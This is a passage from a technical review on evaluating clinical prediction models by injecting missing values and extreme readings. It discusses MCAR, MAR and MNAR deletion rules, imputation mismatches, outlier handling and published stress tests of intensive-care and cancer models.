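Neither check would have caught a change in age spread faintly over a whole X-ray, and a classifier check covers only what the classifier can detect. *PRISM* (2025) presents another X-ray editor. It reports that reconstructing images without an edit hardly changed a disease classifier's outputs, and that in its examples only the targeted attribute crossed the classifier's decision threshold. Afaq and Raza reran that editor on 2,400 requests and, by their own criteria, found unrequested changes in 9.0% of the results.

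Expert review of edited images needs unedited images as a control. For *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026), a radiologist with more than 35 years of experience rated 100 mammograms without knowing which were edited. An editing model had removed suspicious tissue from 70 of them, and the other 30 were real healthy mammograms. The radiologist rated the edited regions as somewhat less healthy than the real ones, though the ratings lay in much the same range. Both the edited and the real mammograms often got only middling marks for the realism of the whole image.

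## How should missing values be injected?

Deleting a value is one of the mildest edits an evaluator can make. It adds nothing false to the record, and the patient's condition doesn't change, so the original label stays correct. Deleting a premise from a written problem is riskier, since the right answer may change. The evaluator still has to decide which values to delete. Two test sets can each lack 20% of their laboratory results but reduce the same model's performance by very different amounts if one is missing results at random and the other is missing the most abnormal ones.

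### Three mechanisms

Statisticians describe gaps with a missingness indicator M, which has one entry per field: 1 if the value is missing and 0 if it is present. Let z stand for all the true values in a record. For a given pattern of gaps m, let z_obs be the values that remain visible and z_mis the hidden ones. Three mechanisms differ in what the probability of the pattern depends on:

Missing completely at random (MCAR): P(M = m | z) = P(M = m)

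Missing at random (MAR): P(M = m | z) = P(M = m | z_obs)

Missing not at random (MNAR): P(M = m | z) depends on z_mis, even when z_obs is held fixed

If values are missing completely at random (MCAR), the gaps are unrelated to the patient, as when a technician drops a tray of samples. Despite the name, values missing at random (MAR) can follow a strict rule, as long as the rule uses only recorded values. For example, a clinic might record everyone's age and skip a test for everyone over 70. If values are missing not at random (MNAR), the gaps depend on the missing values themselves or on something related to them that nobody recorded, such as how ill the patient looked.

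The same gaps can be MAR when a model is developed but MNAR when it is used. *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of gaps that depend on the outcome. Developers have the outcome on file, but a doctor using the finished model does not know it yet.

Take 1,000 invented patients and their blood lactate, which rises in severe illness. Of these patients, 800 have a lactate of 1 and 200 have a lactate of 5, so the mean is 1.8. An evaluator deletes 20% of the values in three different ways. The MCAR rule gives every value the same 20% chance of deletion. The MAR rule deletes half the values of the 400 older patients, 150 of whom have high lactate, and none from the younger patients. The MNAR rule deletes 80% of the high values and 5% of the normal ones. The expected results are:

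| Mechanism | High values deleted | Normal values deleted | Mean of remaining values | Mean of deleted values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCAR | 40 | 160 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| MAR | 75 | 125 | 1.63 | 2.5 |
| MNAR | 160 | 40 | 1.2 | 4.2 |

The error from filling gaps depends on which values were deleted. If the pipeline fills every gap with the training mean of 1.8, then on average the filled values are correct under MCAR, 0.7 too low under MAR and 2.4 too low under MNAR.

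An analyst can correct the MAR case by averaging within age groups. The older patients' remaining values average 2.5 and the younger patients' values average 1.33. Weighting these averages by the group sizes, 400 and 600, gives 1.8 again.

The MNAR case cannot be repaired this way. It leaves 40 high values, 760 normal ones and 200 gaps. MCAR deletion would leave the same counts from a population with 50 high values and 950 normal ones, whose true mean is 1.2. The analyst cannot tell from the remaining lactate values which population they came from. *Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) notes that an analyst facing MNAR gaps has to model the mechanism explicitly and cannot in practice check whether that model is right. An evaluator who injects the gaps avoids this problem, having written the mechanism and kept the deleted values.

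### What 398 census tables can show

It would help evaluators to know which mechanism is common in real data. In *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined 398 public census tables with more than 1,100 columns that contained gaps. For each of these columns, they used the other columns to predict whether a value was missing. The predictions reached an F1 score above 0.9 in 91% of the columns. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted gaps that are real) and recall (the share of real gaps that are predicted). They concluded that missing values are mostly systematic rather than random.

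If other columns really predict which values are missing, that is evidence against MCAR, because under MCAR they would not help. But it does not distinguish MAR from MNAR. In the lactate example, the MNAR rule doesn't use age, yet it removes values for 33% of the older patients and 11% of the younger ones, because high lactate is more common among older patients. An analyst who found that age predicts the gaps might well assume MAR and average within age groups. The result would be 1.22, hardly better than the unadjusted 1.2.

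F1 also depends on how common the gaps are. If a column is 90% empty, always answering "missing" gives a precision of 0.9, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.95. The same strategy scores above 0.9 on any column more than about 82% empty. If the analyst scores the prediction of present values instead, always answering "present" scores above 0.9 on any column less than about 18% empty. An F1 of 0.9 for predicting rare gaps would be impressive, but Zhu and colleagues don't report the share of values missing in each column, so a reader cannot tell how many of the 91% required more than a constant answer.

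Census forms also tell people to skip questions. Age perfectly predicts that a four-year-old's occupation will be blank, but there is no hidden occupation to recover. The census result is a fair reason not to test with MCAR gaps alone, but it doesn't help an evaluator choose between MAR and MNAR. That choice requires knowing how people collected the data.

### Turning a mechanism into a deletion rule

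An evaluator can inject gaps under any of the three mechanisms with one procedure:

1. Choose the fields that will lose values and the fields that will stay complete. A MAR rule needs at least one complete field to depend on.
2. Give each value a deletion probability σ(α + βv), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into a probability. For MAR, v comes from the complete fields, and for MNAR it is the value at risk of deletion. For MCAR, β is 0.
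3. Fix β, which sets the strength and direction of the dependence. Then solve for the intercept α that makes the average deletion probability equal to the wanted overall rate. The average rises steadily with α, so a computer can find the answer by repeatedly halving an interval.
4. For each value, draw a random number between 0 and 1, and delete the value if the number is below its deletion probability.
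5. Run the whole pipeline on the result, including whatever it does to fill gaps, and score the predictions against the original labels.
6. Repeat with new random draws, to see how much the score varies by luck.

Changing β without solving for α again also changes the overall deletion rate, which spoils the comparison. For the lactate example, let v be 1 for a high value and 0 for a normal one. A 20% MCAR rule has α = −1.39. The MNAR rule has β = 4.33 and α = −2.94, which gives the deletion probabilities of 80% for high values and 5% for normal ones. If the evaluator added β = 4.33 but left α at −1.39, the rule would delete 95% of the high values and 20% of the normal ones, or 35% overall. The model would probably do worse than under MCAR, but the evaluator couldn't tell how much of the drop in performance came from the mechanism and how much from the extra missing values.

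Even when the mechanism and rate are fixed, the test depends on the sign of β. Suppose doctors tend not to record normal results, and the evaluator imitates them by deleting 200 of the 800 normal lactate values. This is also MNAR deletion at 20%, but the observed mean rises to 2.0 instead of falling to 1.2. Published simulations also differ in the direction of the effect. Alzahrani (2026), in *Communication-constrained multiagent risk estimation*, uses a coefficient of 1.8, which makes the odds of deletion about six times as high for a positive finding as for a negative one. Tsvetanova and colleagues use 0.5, but their indicator is 1 when a value is present, so high values in their data are somewhat less likely to go missing. Anyone who copies a coefficient from another study has to check whether 1 means missing or present. An evaluator without firm grounds for choosing β can try several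 values of both signs, or let a program search for the most damaging rule, as Zhu and colleagues do.

Fields can also lose their values together. The procedure above draws separately for each field, which suits the trauma records that Catoire and colleagues obtained from a hospital in Bordeaux. Of 678 patients, 36 lacked two of the three fields that had gaps and 2 lacked all three, about what unrelated gaps at the same rates would produce. Separate draws would be wrong for a laboratory where one broken analyser removes ten results at once. As with other edits, the evaluator must also update the fields that depend on a deleted value, or a leftover "high lactate" flag will reveal that the value was high.

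### Filling the gaps as the live system does

The fifth step includes the whole pipeline because software often replaces a missing value before the model receives it. The paper on *Jenga*, the error-injection library introduced earlier, gives an example. A model used people's ages, some of which were missing. A software engineer who did not know how the model worked wrote code that replaced each missing age with zero, so the model treated those people as toddlers. A test that passed records with missing ages straight to the model would have missed the fault.

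Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake and fill the gaps too accurately. Multiple imputation, which is commonly recommended in medical research, fills each gap several times with plausible values drawn from a statistical model and then combines the results. The imputation model normally has to include the outcome. A test set records the outcome, but a live system has to make its prediction before anyone knows it, so the test scores predictions based on information that the live system will not have.

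Tsvetanova and colleagues measured how much such mismatches matter. They simulated 100,000 patients for developing a model and another 100,000 for validating it, with two predictors and an outcome that 20% of the patients had. They removed 10%, 20% or 50% of one predictor's values under five mechanisms, and the mechanism could change between development and validation. They label one mechanism MCAR, but its gaps depend on the hidden value, so it is MNAR. They also varied other settings, which gave 600 scenarios, and ran each one 100 times. They filled the gaps by several methods, including the mean, a regression on the other predictor, and multiple imputation with and without the outcome. They also tried dropping incomplete records and using pattern submodels, which are separate models for each combination of available fields.

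For live systems that require complete records, multiple imputation that included the outcome gave accurate performance estimates when the gaps depended on visible values or on the outcome. When the gaps depended on the missing values themselves, every method gave biased estimates. For live systems that accept gaps, validating with a different method from the live one, even a seemingly more sophisticated one, usually gave a biased estimate, regardless of how the developers had built the model. Tsvetanova and colleagues therefore recommend handling gaps in validation exactly as the live system will. The matching method has zero bias by definition in their study, because they measure bias as the difference from its result.

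One study compared ways of handling missing values in data on 6,600 lung surgery patients, 204 of whom died within 90 days. Regression imputation and multiple imputation usually gave similar results, while filling in the mean or dropping incomplete records could give results quite different from both. The registry had removed every variable with more than 20% of its values missing before the researchers received the data, which may have made the methods look more alike than they are.

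Tsvetanova and colleagues give a real example of this mismatch in QRISK, a widely used calculator of cardiovascular risk. Its developers used multiple imputation that included the outcome, but the calculator fills in average values for anything a user leaves blank. A test of QRISK with injected gaps should fill them with those same averages. Since the original records are complete, the evaluator can score them too, and the difference between the two scores is the effect of the gaps.

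### Testing a trained model with *Jenga*

*Jenga* divides this procedure into three parts. A task holds a dataset and a model, a corruption damages chosen records, and an evaluator applies the corruption to copies of the test set and scores the model on each copy. The user defines a corruption by naming a column, the fraction of rows to damage, and whether the rows are selected completely at random, based on other columns, or based on the damaged column itself. The same three options are available for all the library's error types, so noise, for example, can be added mainly to high values. The library can also delete values from records where the model's predictions are more certain, or from those where they are less certain.

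The library's developers tried it on a logistic regression that predicts from demographic data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained the model on complete data, then deleted 1%, 10%, 50% or 99% of the values in one column of the test set, repeating each setting ten times under each mechanism. They filled the gaps with a placeholder symbol, the column's most common value, or the predictions of a neural network trained for the purpose.

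The choice of column made a large difference. Deleting the type of employer had almost no effect, and deleting less than half of the occupation values had little. Deleting education did more harm, and deleting marital status did the most. No method of filling gaps was best in every case. The placeholder often worked well, while the neural network helped when much of the education column was missing. For marital status, MNAR gaps seemed easier to handle than the other kinds, so evaluators cannot assume that MNAR is always the worst case. The harm depends on which values are missing and whether the model relied on them.

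The developers concluded that their model could not handle missing values reliably, even with imputation, and that data scientists should add checks on incoming data. *Jenga* has a second evaluator that tests such checks by recording whether a given set of rules, such as "education must not be blank", would have caught the corruption that worsened the model's performance.

*Jenga* damages only the test data, which is the right design for deciding whether to trust an existing model, because that model's training data are fixed. Zhu and colleagues object that this design misses the effects of flawed training data, a fair objection if the question is how to build a model.

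### The same cases at the same rate

A fair comparison of missingness mechanisms requires the same patients and the same number of missing values. Alzahrani does this in a benchmark that compares 12 prediction methods on simulated adults with sore throats. The models predict whether the bacterium group A streptococcus caused the illness. Each of the 270,000 test cases appears in four versions with the same true values and the same label. In the base version, nine of the twelve fields each lose 10% of their values completely at random (MCAR), as in the training data. In the other three versions, each of the nine fields loses an expected 30% of its values, under MCAR, MAR or MNAR. Under MAR, the chance that a value is missing depends on the other three fields, age, duration of symptoms and cough, which are always present.

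Alzahrani scores predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and predicting the training prevalence for everyone scores about 0.0897. Logistic regression scores 0.0699 on the base version, 0.0723 under MAR, 0.0737 under MCAR and 0.0773 under MNAR. Its advantage over the constant prediction is thus about 12% smaller under MAR than on the base version, 19% smaller under MCAR and 37% smaller under MNAR, although all three have the same expected rate of missing values. The four other main models also score best on the base version, followed by MAR, MCAR and MNAR.

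MAR gaps probably did less harm than MCAR gaps because the MAR rule deletes more values from patients with a cough, and in this simulation a cough makes streptococcus less likely. The gaps therefore fell more often on patients whose risk was already low. A rule that deleted more values from patients without a cough could have made MAR gaps more harmful than MCAR gaps. The MNAR rule mostly hides positive findings, such as a fever or pus on the tonsils, which would have raised the predicted risk.

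The mechanism also affected which model scored best. On the base version, an additive boosting model scored better than a boosted-tree model with extra summary features (0.0702 against 0.0710). Under MNAR, the boosted-tree model scored better (0.0770 against 0.0783). The differences are small and every patient is simulated, so they give no reason to prefer either model in a clinic. But they show that an evaluator who uses MCAR gaps to choose between models could choose differently with MNAR gaps.

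### Training under one mechanism and testing under another

In the sore-throat benchmark, all the models trained on MCAR gaps. Salvador, Sequeira and Cardoso (2026), in *When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter?*, varied the gaps in training as well. They took 36 complete datasets, deleted values separately from the training and test parts, and trained a small neural network on the result. In some runs, the mechanism changed between training and testing while the rate stayed at 10% or 50%. In others, only the rate changed. Their recovery ratio is the accuracy with gaps divided by the accuracy on complete data, so a ratio of 1 means that the gaps did not reduce accuracy.

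Five established methods for filling in missing values had average recovery ratios of 0.70 to 0.72 when the missingness mechanism changed between training and test, and 0.69 to 0.70 when the missing rate changed. In separate runs on 98 datasets, where training and test missingness matched, the same five had ratios of 0.86 to 0.89, even with missing rates of up to 80%. The two sets of runs used different datasets, so comparing them shows only roughly how much a mismatch lowers recovery, but the difference is large.

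Salvador and colleagues also built their own method, which trains the part that fills the gaps together with the classifier, so that it learns to fill in whatever helps the prediction. They compared it with the best of the five in each setting, chosen with hindsight from the test results:

| Mechanism in training | Mechanism in testing | Accuracy gained by the joint method |
|---|---|---|
| MCAR | MNAR | +0.178 |
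| MAR | MNAR | +0.154 |
| MNAR | MCAR | +0.135 |
| MCAR | MAR | −0.013 |
| MAR | MCAR | −0.025 |
| MNAR | MAR | −0.027 |

The joint method greatly improved results in every test with MNAR gaps and slightly worsened them in every test with MAR gaps, so an evaluator who tried only MAR gaps would have rejected it.

When the missing rate changes between training and testing, the joint method's benefit seems to depend on the test rate. Salvador and colleagues attribute it to the size of the increase, but their figures fit that explanation less well. Going from 10% to 30% is the same increase as going from 30% to 50%, but the joint method lost 0.015 in accuracy in the first case and gained 0.143 in the second. It gained whenever at least half of the test values were missing, whatever the training rate. Part of the gain may also come from how the joint method is trained, since it randomly hides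 extra values during training and the established methods do not.

The study's results are also a reason to score predictions rather than filled values. Methods that filled in values closer to the true ones tended to give better predictions, but the rank correlation was only 0.16 in one set of experiments and 0.32 in another. An evaluator who has deleted the values can easily compare the filled values with the true ones, but that comparison would be a poor substitute for running the model.

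### When a gap predicts the label

Whether a value is missing sometimes predicts the outcome better than the value itself. Catoire and colleagues used the Bordeaux data to predict which patients had severe injuries after a high-speed accident. One predictor, hypoxaemia (too little oxygen in the blood), was missing for 48 of the 147 patients with severe injuries (33%) and 73 of the 531 others (14%). Their counts imply that 40% of patients with a missing value had severe injuries, compared with 18% of patients recorded as having hypoxaemia and 18% of those recorded as not having it.

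In Catoire and colleagues' data, the oxygen measurement was missing more often among the more severely injured patients. Their suggested explanation, that staff may skip the measurement in patients who seem stable, is plausible but would produce the opposite pattern. An evaluator who had chosen the sign of β from that explanation would have tested the wrong shift.

They distinguish two probabilities that a model can aim for when some fields are missing:

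P(y | x_obs) and P(y | x_obs, m)

The left-hand one uses only the visible values, and the right-hand one also uses the pattern of gaps. A model can learn the right-hand one under any missingness mechanism, because the training data contain the visible values and their labels for each pattern. Pattern submodels do this directly, and flexible models do it too if the pipeline fills gaps with a recognisable fixed value. The left-hand one is harder to learn because it requires knowing how the label relates to oxygen levels among patients whose oxygen nobody recorded, which is generally possible only when the gaps are MAR or close to it.

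Using the pattern of missing values can only improve the best achievable prediction, as long as the pattern's relationship to the outcome stays the same. A missingness shift is a change in which values are missing, or why they are missing, between development and use. Suppose 22% of a hospital's patients have severe injuries, and a model uses only whether the oxygen field is blank, predicting a 40% risk if it is and 18% if it is not. If the hospital starts measuring oxygen routinely, the model will predict 18% for everyone, even though the patients are the same. If a software fault empties the field, it will predict 40% for those same patients.

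Catoire and colleagues argue that such a distortion can cancel the benefit of using the pattern of missing values but would not affect a sound estimate of P(y | x_obs). They did not measure how large the effect is. Their theory also limits the advice, because P(y | x_obs) is hard to learn in the MNAR settings where developers might most want a model that ignores which values are missing.

Their comparison of methods on the Bordeaux data provides little evidence on whether the gaps carry information. Pattern submodels had a Brier score of 0.165, multiple imputation 0.228, and multiple imputation with added indicators for the gaps 0.299. Predicting a 22% risk for every patient would have scored 0.170, so both imputation methods did worse than a constant prediction and the pattern submodels did only slightly better. Catoire and colleagues attribute the worst result to an omitted interaction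 between predictors and gaps, but that would not explain why plain multiple imputation also did badly. The simple counts are better evidence that the gaps carry information.

MCAR deletion is the least realistic mechanism, but it is a good test of whether a model relies on which values are missing. Deleting a recorded value at random does not make the patient sicker, so a sound model's average predicted risk should barely change. If an evaluator deletes 20% of the recorded oxygen values, the simple model's average prediction rises from 22% to about 25%, while the true share of severe injuries stays at 22%. This would reveal the problem before any hospital changed its recording habits.

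Deletion can also imitate a particular missingness shift, such as the one between the first and second hospitals in the earlier example. An evaluator can delete the results of 40 of the first hospital's 80 tested sick patients and run the model again. Deletion assumes that the newly untested patients resemble those who had the test, while weighting assumes that they resemble those who already went untested. If the model errs on 30% of the 40 edited records, deletion gives 28 errors per 100 sick patients (4 among those still tested, 12 among the edited records and 12 among those already untested), compared with 40 from weighting. Such a disagreement would suggest that doctors chose whom to test based on something that affects the model's errors.

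Deleting values can show how a model will perform if a hospital measures less, but not if it measures more, because the extra values were never recorded. Filling the gaps with estimates would test the model on those estimates rather than on real measurements. To learn how a model will perform once a measurement becomes routine, someone has to take that measurement in a sample of patients who would otherwise have gone without it.

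## How should extreme values be injected?

Unlike a blank field, an extreme value looks like any other entry, and the right response depends on where it came from. A heart rate of 180 beats per minute can belong to a patient in danger, and a model that predicts risk should respond to it. A weight of 154 kg can be a 70 kg patient's weight entered in pounds, and the system should flag or convert it. A heart rate of 800 is impossible, and the system should reject it. If an evaluator mixes all three kinds in one test set and reports a single score, nobody can tell whether an unchanged prediction is a success or a failure.

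| Kind of value | Example | Correct behaviour | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare but real | Heart rate of 180 | Respond | Change in predicted risk, and alarms raised |
| Recording error | 70 kg entered as 154 | Flag or repair | Share of errors caught, and share of genuine values wrongly changed |
| Impossible | Heart rate of 800 | Reject | Share rejected, and the prediction that follows |

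You can't always tell from the number alone whether an extreme value is real or a measurement error. A heart rate of zero may mean a cardiac arrest or a loose lead. An alarm is right in both cases, because someone should go and check.

Rejecting a value can also do harm. If the system replaces it with the average, a patient with a failing heart and a faulty monitor looks healthy. The test therefore has to include the replacement step, as it does with injected missing values.

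### Four ways to inject extremes

In a sweep, the evaluator takes one record, varies one field across its range while holding the others fixed, and plots the prediction. The plot shows whether the model responds at both ends of the range, at one end or not at all. A sweep is easy to run and read, but few illnesses change only one measurement.

Changing several fields together resembles real illness more closely than changing one field alone. For example, the evaluator might raise heart rate and breathing rate while lowering blood pressure. Someone with medical knowledge has to choose the combinations, because drawing each value independently can produce a set of values that no illness would cause.

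Multiplying entries by a constant can simulate recording errors. The evaluator can use 2.2 for pounds entered as kilograms, 10 for a slipped decimal point, or 1,000 for grams entered as kilograms, and can apply it to a whole column or to scattered cells. *Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), a study of anomaly detection in tables, multiplies chosen columns by a drift factor at several levels of severity, which resembles the error from a badly calibrated instrument. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025) introduces TabPFN, a neural network that predicts from small tables, and tests it by giving each cell a 2% chance of being multiplied by a random number between 0 and a set maximum. A low rate per cell can mean a much higher rate per record. At 2% per cell, 29% of records with 17 fields and 87% of records with 100 fields contain at least one altered value.

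*No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) injects a more varied set of errors into simulated reports of material properties. The largest class, at 18% of the errors, multiplies or divides a value by 10 or 1,000. Others include misread digits, dropped decimal points and a related quantity stored in the wrong place. The procedure discards any corruption smaller than about 5%, because nobody could tell it from ordinary measurement error.

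The most general method is to mix in a contaminating distribution. Peter Huber published the standard formula in 1964, and Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, begins a lecture course with his approach:

F = (1 − ε)Φ + εH

Here Φ is the assumed distribution (a standard bell curve in Huber's case), ε is the fraction of bad values, and H is the distribution of the bad values. A wide H with the same centre gives occasional large errors in both directions. If H is the original distribution stretched tenfold, the formula describes slipped decimal points, so multiplication is a special case. Unlike drawing fresh values from H, multiplying keeps each bad entry linked to the true one, so the evaluator can check whether a repair recovers the true value.

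### One bad reading in a hundred

Suppose that heart rates in a hospital have a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 15, and a software fault multiplies 1% of them by ten. The mean of the damaged batch is

0.99 × 80 + 0.01 × 800 = 87.2

The average square of the original readings is 80² + 15² = 6,625, and for the multiplied readings it is 100 times larger. The variance of the damaged batch is therefore

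0.99 × 6,625 + 0.01 × 662,500 − 87.2² ≈ 5,580

which gives a standard deviation of about 75. Many pipelines standardise a reading before the model receives it, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. On the original figures, a real heart rate of 140 is (140 − 80) / 15 = 4 standard deviations above the mean. If the pipeline recalculates both figures from the damaged batch, the same reading is only (140 − 87.2) / 75, or about 0.7, above it. An error in 1% of the readings has made every genuine emergency look ordinary.

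A pipeline that keeps the mean and standard deviation from training avoids this. The good readings keep their normalized values, and only the multiplied ones degrade the model's output. A typical multiplied reading, 800, is 48 standard deviations above the mean, and its effect depends on the model's design.

A linear model extrapolates. For example, if a logistic regression gives the log-odds of death as −3 + 0.5z, where z is the standardised heart rate, the predicted risk keeps rising with heart rate. A decision tree splits the range into intervals and predicts one risk for each. If its last split is at 120, with a risk of 5% below and 30% above, it predicts 30% for both 121 and 800. The table gives the predicted risks, including those of a linear model whose pipeline clips z at 3, replacing anything higher with 3.

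| Heart rate | Linear | Linear, clipped | Linear, restandardised on the batch | Tree | Tree, restandardised on the batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 140 | 27% | 18% | 7% | 30% | 5% |
| 180 | 58% | 18% | 8% | 30% | 5% |
| 800 (an error) | nearly 100% | 18% | 85% | 30% | 30% |

With the alarm threshold set at 25%, both restandardised models miss the real emergencies and raise an alarm only for the false reading. If the evaluator injects only errors, the tree looks safer than the linear model, because a value of 800 cannot push the tree's prediction above 30%. Testing across a range of real heart rates shows that the tree also cannot distinguish 125 from 180. The TabPFN paper makes a similar comparison on simple curves. CatBoost, a method that combines many trees, fits the curves only in flat steps but avoids the catastrophic failures of linear regression.

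Clipping is a common protection against outliers, but here it turns all readings above 125 into 125, so the predicted risk stops at 18% and the alarm never sounds, even in an emergency. It also turns the impossible 800 into a believable 125, so the error goes unnoticed. A limit based on percentiles has the same problem, because the highest 1% of readings may come from the patients who most need attention. A safer limit lies beyond any reading a living patient could have, and the system should reject values past it instead of clipping them. To find a harmful limit, an evaluator can sweep the raw reading, see where the predicted risk levels off, and ask a doctor whether patients beyond that point need different care.

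### Detecting errors without erasing emergencies

A simple rule flags any reading more than three standard deviations from the mean. At 1% contamination, it would catch a typical error of 800, which lies 9.5 standard deviations above the contaminated mean. At 10% contamination, the errors raise the mean to 152 and the standard deviation to 222, so 800 is only 2.9 standard deviations away and the rule misses it. The median is about 82, and a spread calculated from typical distances to the median is about 17, so the same reading lies 42 spreads above the median.

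The better rule still flags a real heart rate of 140, which lies 3.4 spreads from the center. A measure of rarity can show that a value is unusual, but not whether it is an error. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* suggests using TabPFN's estimate of how probable a record is to detect fraud, equipment failures, medical emergencies or low-quality data. A hospital should treat an emergency and discard bad data, so it would need another way to tell them apart.

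Recording errors often follow a more specific pattern. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* looks for values displaced by a power of ten. It compares a flagged value with the median of its group on a base-10 logarithmic scale and repairs it if the gap is within 0.12 of a non-zero whole number. A value is therefore treated as ten times too large if it is between 7.6 and 13.2 times the median. If a patient's readings have a median of 80, the rule would repair an entry of 790 but not one of 140. This is fairly safe for heart rates, which cannot rise tenfold. But C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation, can rise that much in an infection, and the repair would then erase evidence of the illness. An evaluator should therefore inject both errors and genuine extremes into each field separately, and count the genuine values that the repair changes as well as the errors it catches.

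### Testing intensive-care models on severe illness

The largest of these tests on medical models is in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (Pias, Afrose and colleagues, 2025), which examines whether models that predict death react when a patient's measurements become dangerous. Ordinary test sets contain few such patients, and only 13.2% of the patients in the paper's main dataset died.

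That dataset, MIMIC-III, has 48 hours of intensive-care measurements for each of 21,139 stays. A second, eICU, has 30,681 similar records. The cancer data, used to predict five-year survival, came from the American SEER registry programme and covered 248,751 breast cancer cases and 205,555 lung cancer cases.

The intensive-care models included logistic regression, a transformer and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a series of measurements in order. They also included a channel-wise LSTM, which first processes each measurement separately, and three methods that combine decision trees (random forest, AdaBoost and XGBoost). For cancer, Pias and colleagues used the tree methods and a multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network.

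One study built 177,507 intensive-care test cases from the records of a few real survivors with healthy measurements. For 7,075 of these, it changed only one field, going through the field's observed range in steps of 1 and generating 48 hourly readings around each value. Another 42,500 changed two fields together, and 126,950 changed several at once, including blood pressure, glucose, breathing rate, heart rate and temperature. A further 970 varied the Glasgow Coma Scale, which adds scores for eye, motor and verbal responses into a total from 3 (deeply unconscious) to 15 (fully alert).

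In the last 12 cases, health deteriorates over the 48 hours. One measurement worsens in nine of them, and several worsen in the other three. Pias and colleagues made these cases by gradient ascent. Starting from the healthy record, they calculated how a small change in each measurement would affect the LSTM's loss, changed the record slightly in the direction that raised the loss fastest, and repeated the step.

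The share of cases in which three of the models gave a suitably high risk was:

| Model | One field in a critical range | Several fields in critical ranges | Deteriorating cases detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 37.7% | 6.2% | 4 of 12 |
| LSTM | 37.8% | 45.7% | 8 of 12 |
| Channel-wise LSTM | 22.4% | 69.3% | 4 of 12 |

The ranking of the models depends on whether extreme values are injected into one field or several at once. The channel-wise LSTM is the worst of the three on single-field changes and the best on combined ones, while logistic regression falls from about level with the LSTM to last. Pias and colleagues attribute part of logistic regression's failure to negative coefficients on 13 of its 17 measurements. A linear model can also respond at only one end of a field's range. When single fields were varied in these three models, only the LSTM's curve for systolic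 blood pressure had the U shape expected when both very low and very high values are dangerous. The transformer responded more than the LSTM and had the same U shape for systolic pressure, but it failed to detect very slow breathing or very high temperatures. The random forest responded to most fields, while XGBoost and AdaBoost hardly responded.

The coma scores revealed a different fault in the channel-wise LSTM, which predicted almost no risk for 15 severe injuries. It also predicted a 1% risk of death for a patient with a total score of 10, but a 58% risk for a less impaired patient with a score of 12. Logistic regression handled these cases best, predicting a risk of at least 30% for every severe injury.

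Pias and colleagues report that the mortality models failed to recognise 66% of the injuries in their synthesised cases. That figure depends on how many cases of each kind they built, so it doesn't mean that the models would miss two thirds of badly injured patients in a hospital.

They also examined the LSTM's 16 neurons to find where the response was lost. They averaged the neurons' activation over the low, normal and high ranges of each field, then compared the averages. On a scale from 0 to 1, most differences were between 0.01 and 0.04. For low temperature and fast breathing, which the model did respond to, the differences were between 0.14 and 0.16. Few neurons reacted to glucose or diastolic pressure, so the information had largely disappeared before the model's final step and changing the alarm threshold would not recover it.

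### What is the correct answer for an invented patient?

Nobody knows whether an edited patient would have died. Two doctors reviewed 18 of the intensive-care cases (the 12 deteriorating ones and six with several altered fields) and gave each a risk between 0 and 1. Pias and colleagues labelled the other 177,489 from published reference ranges. They counted a case as a death if the patient's measurements stayed in a critical range, and the model was supposed to predict a high risk for it.

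This is reasonable as a rule for alarms. The threshold in the plots of the mortality models is a 22% risk, and few doctors would object to an alarm for a patient whose blood pressure has been dangerously low for two days. It is much weaker as a prediction of what happens to patients, and the breast cancer tests show how far a reasonable alarm rule can be from an accurate prediction.

Pias and colleagues changed the tumour grade in real patients' records and labelled grades 2 to 4 as low survival. Their perceptron raised an alarm for only 7.4% of the grade 3 cases made from survivors' records, which they count as a failure. But of the 81,749 real grade 3 patients in the same dataset, 66,121 (81%) survived. The alarm is raised when predicted survival falls below 71%, so a perfectly accurate model given only the grade would predict 81% and fail every one of these cases. About 30% of the survivors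 in the dataset already had grade 3 tumours, so the edit left their records unchanged and the labelling rule replaced their known outcome with the opposite one.

The range of a sweep can also make its results misleading. Pias and colleagues set theirs by the smallest and largest values in the data, so it includes any recording errors. For tumours, the range ran from 0 to 986 mm, nearly a metre. The cases are spread almost evenly across it, so about four fifths have tumours wider than 20 cm. The lung cancer model raised an alarm in 80.1% of the tumour-size cases, but a model that raised an alarm only for tumours larger than about 196 mm would score the same. A narrower range would not change the result for the breast cancer model, which raised no alarm at any size.

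Editing one value at a time can produce impossible patients. Diastolic blood pressure is the lower of the two pressures in each heartbeat, so a record is impossible if a sweep raises it to 130 and leaves systolic pressure at a healthy 115. Such a record should be rejected. A low predicted risk for it is weak evidence of how the model would treat a real patient with high blood pressure. Changing the two pressures together avoids the problem.

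Comparing two predictions only requires assuming that the altered patient is sicker than the healthy one, which is a weaker assumption than labelling the altered patient as a death. Pias and colleagues made this comparison for cases with six measurements in their high critical ranges. The channel-wise LSTM predicted a higher risk for the altered patient in over 90% of cases, and the LSTM did so in about two thirds. Logistic regression predicted a lower risk in every case. This result is the strongest evidence in the study and is hard to dismiss, whatever the true risk of death. Its breadth is limited, however, because all the sweeps and combined changes start from the same five patients.

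Doctors judged the labels of the gradient-ascent cases to be correct, but the method favours the LSTM. Since the starting patient survived, raising the LSTM's loss presumably meant raising its predicted risk of death. The procedure therefore changed the measurements that the LSTM responds to, and would have left the others unchanged. This may be why the LSTM detected twice as many of the 12 cases as either of the other two models. Gradient ascent is useful for finding the measurements a model relies on, but a plain sweep is better for finding any that it fails to respond to.

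### Changing the training data

Pias and colleagues tried three ways to compensate for the shortage of deaths in the training data. SMOTE creates extra records of the rarer outcome by interpolating between existing ones. AdaSyn does the same but creates more records where the outcome is hard to learn. Reweighting makes each rare record count more in training.

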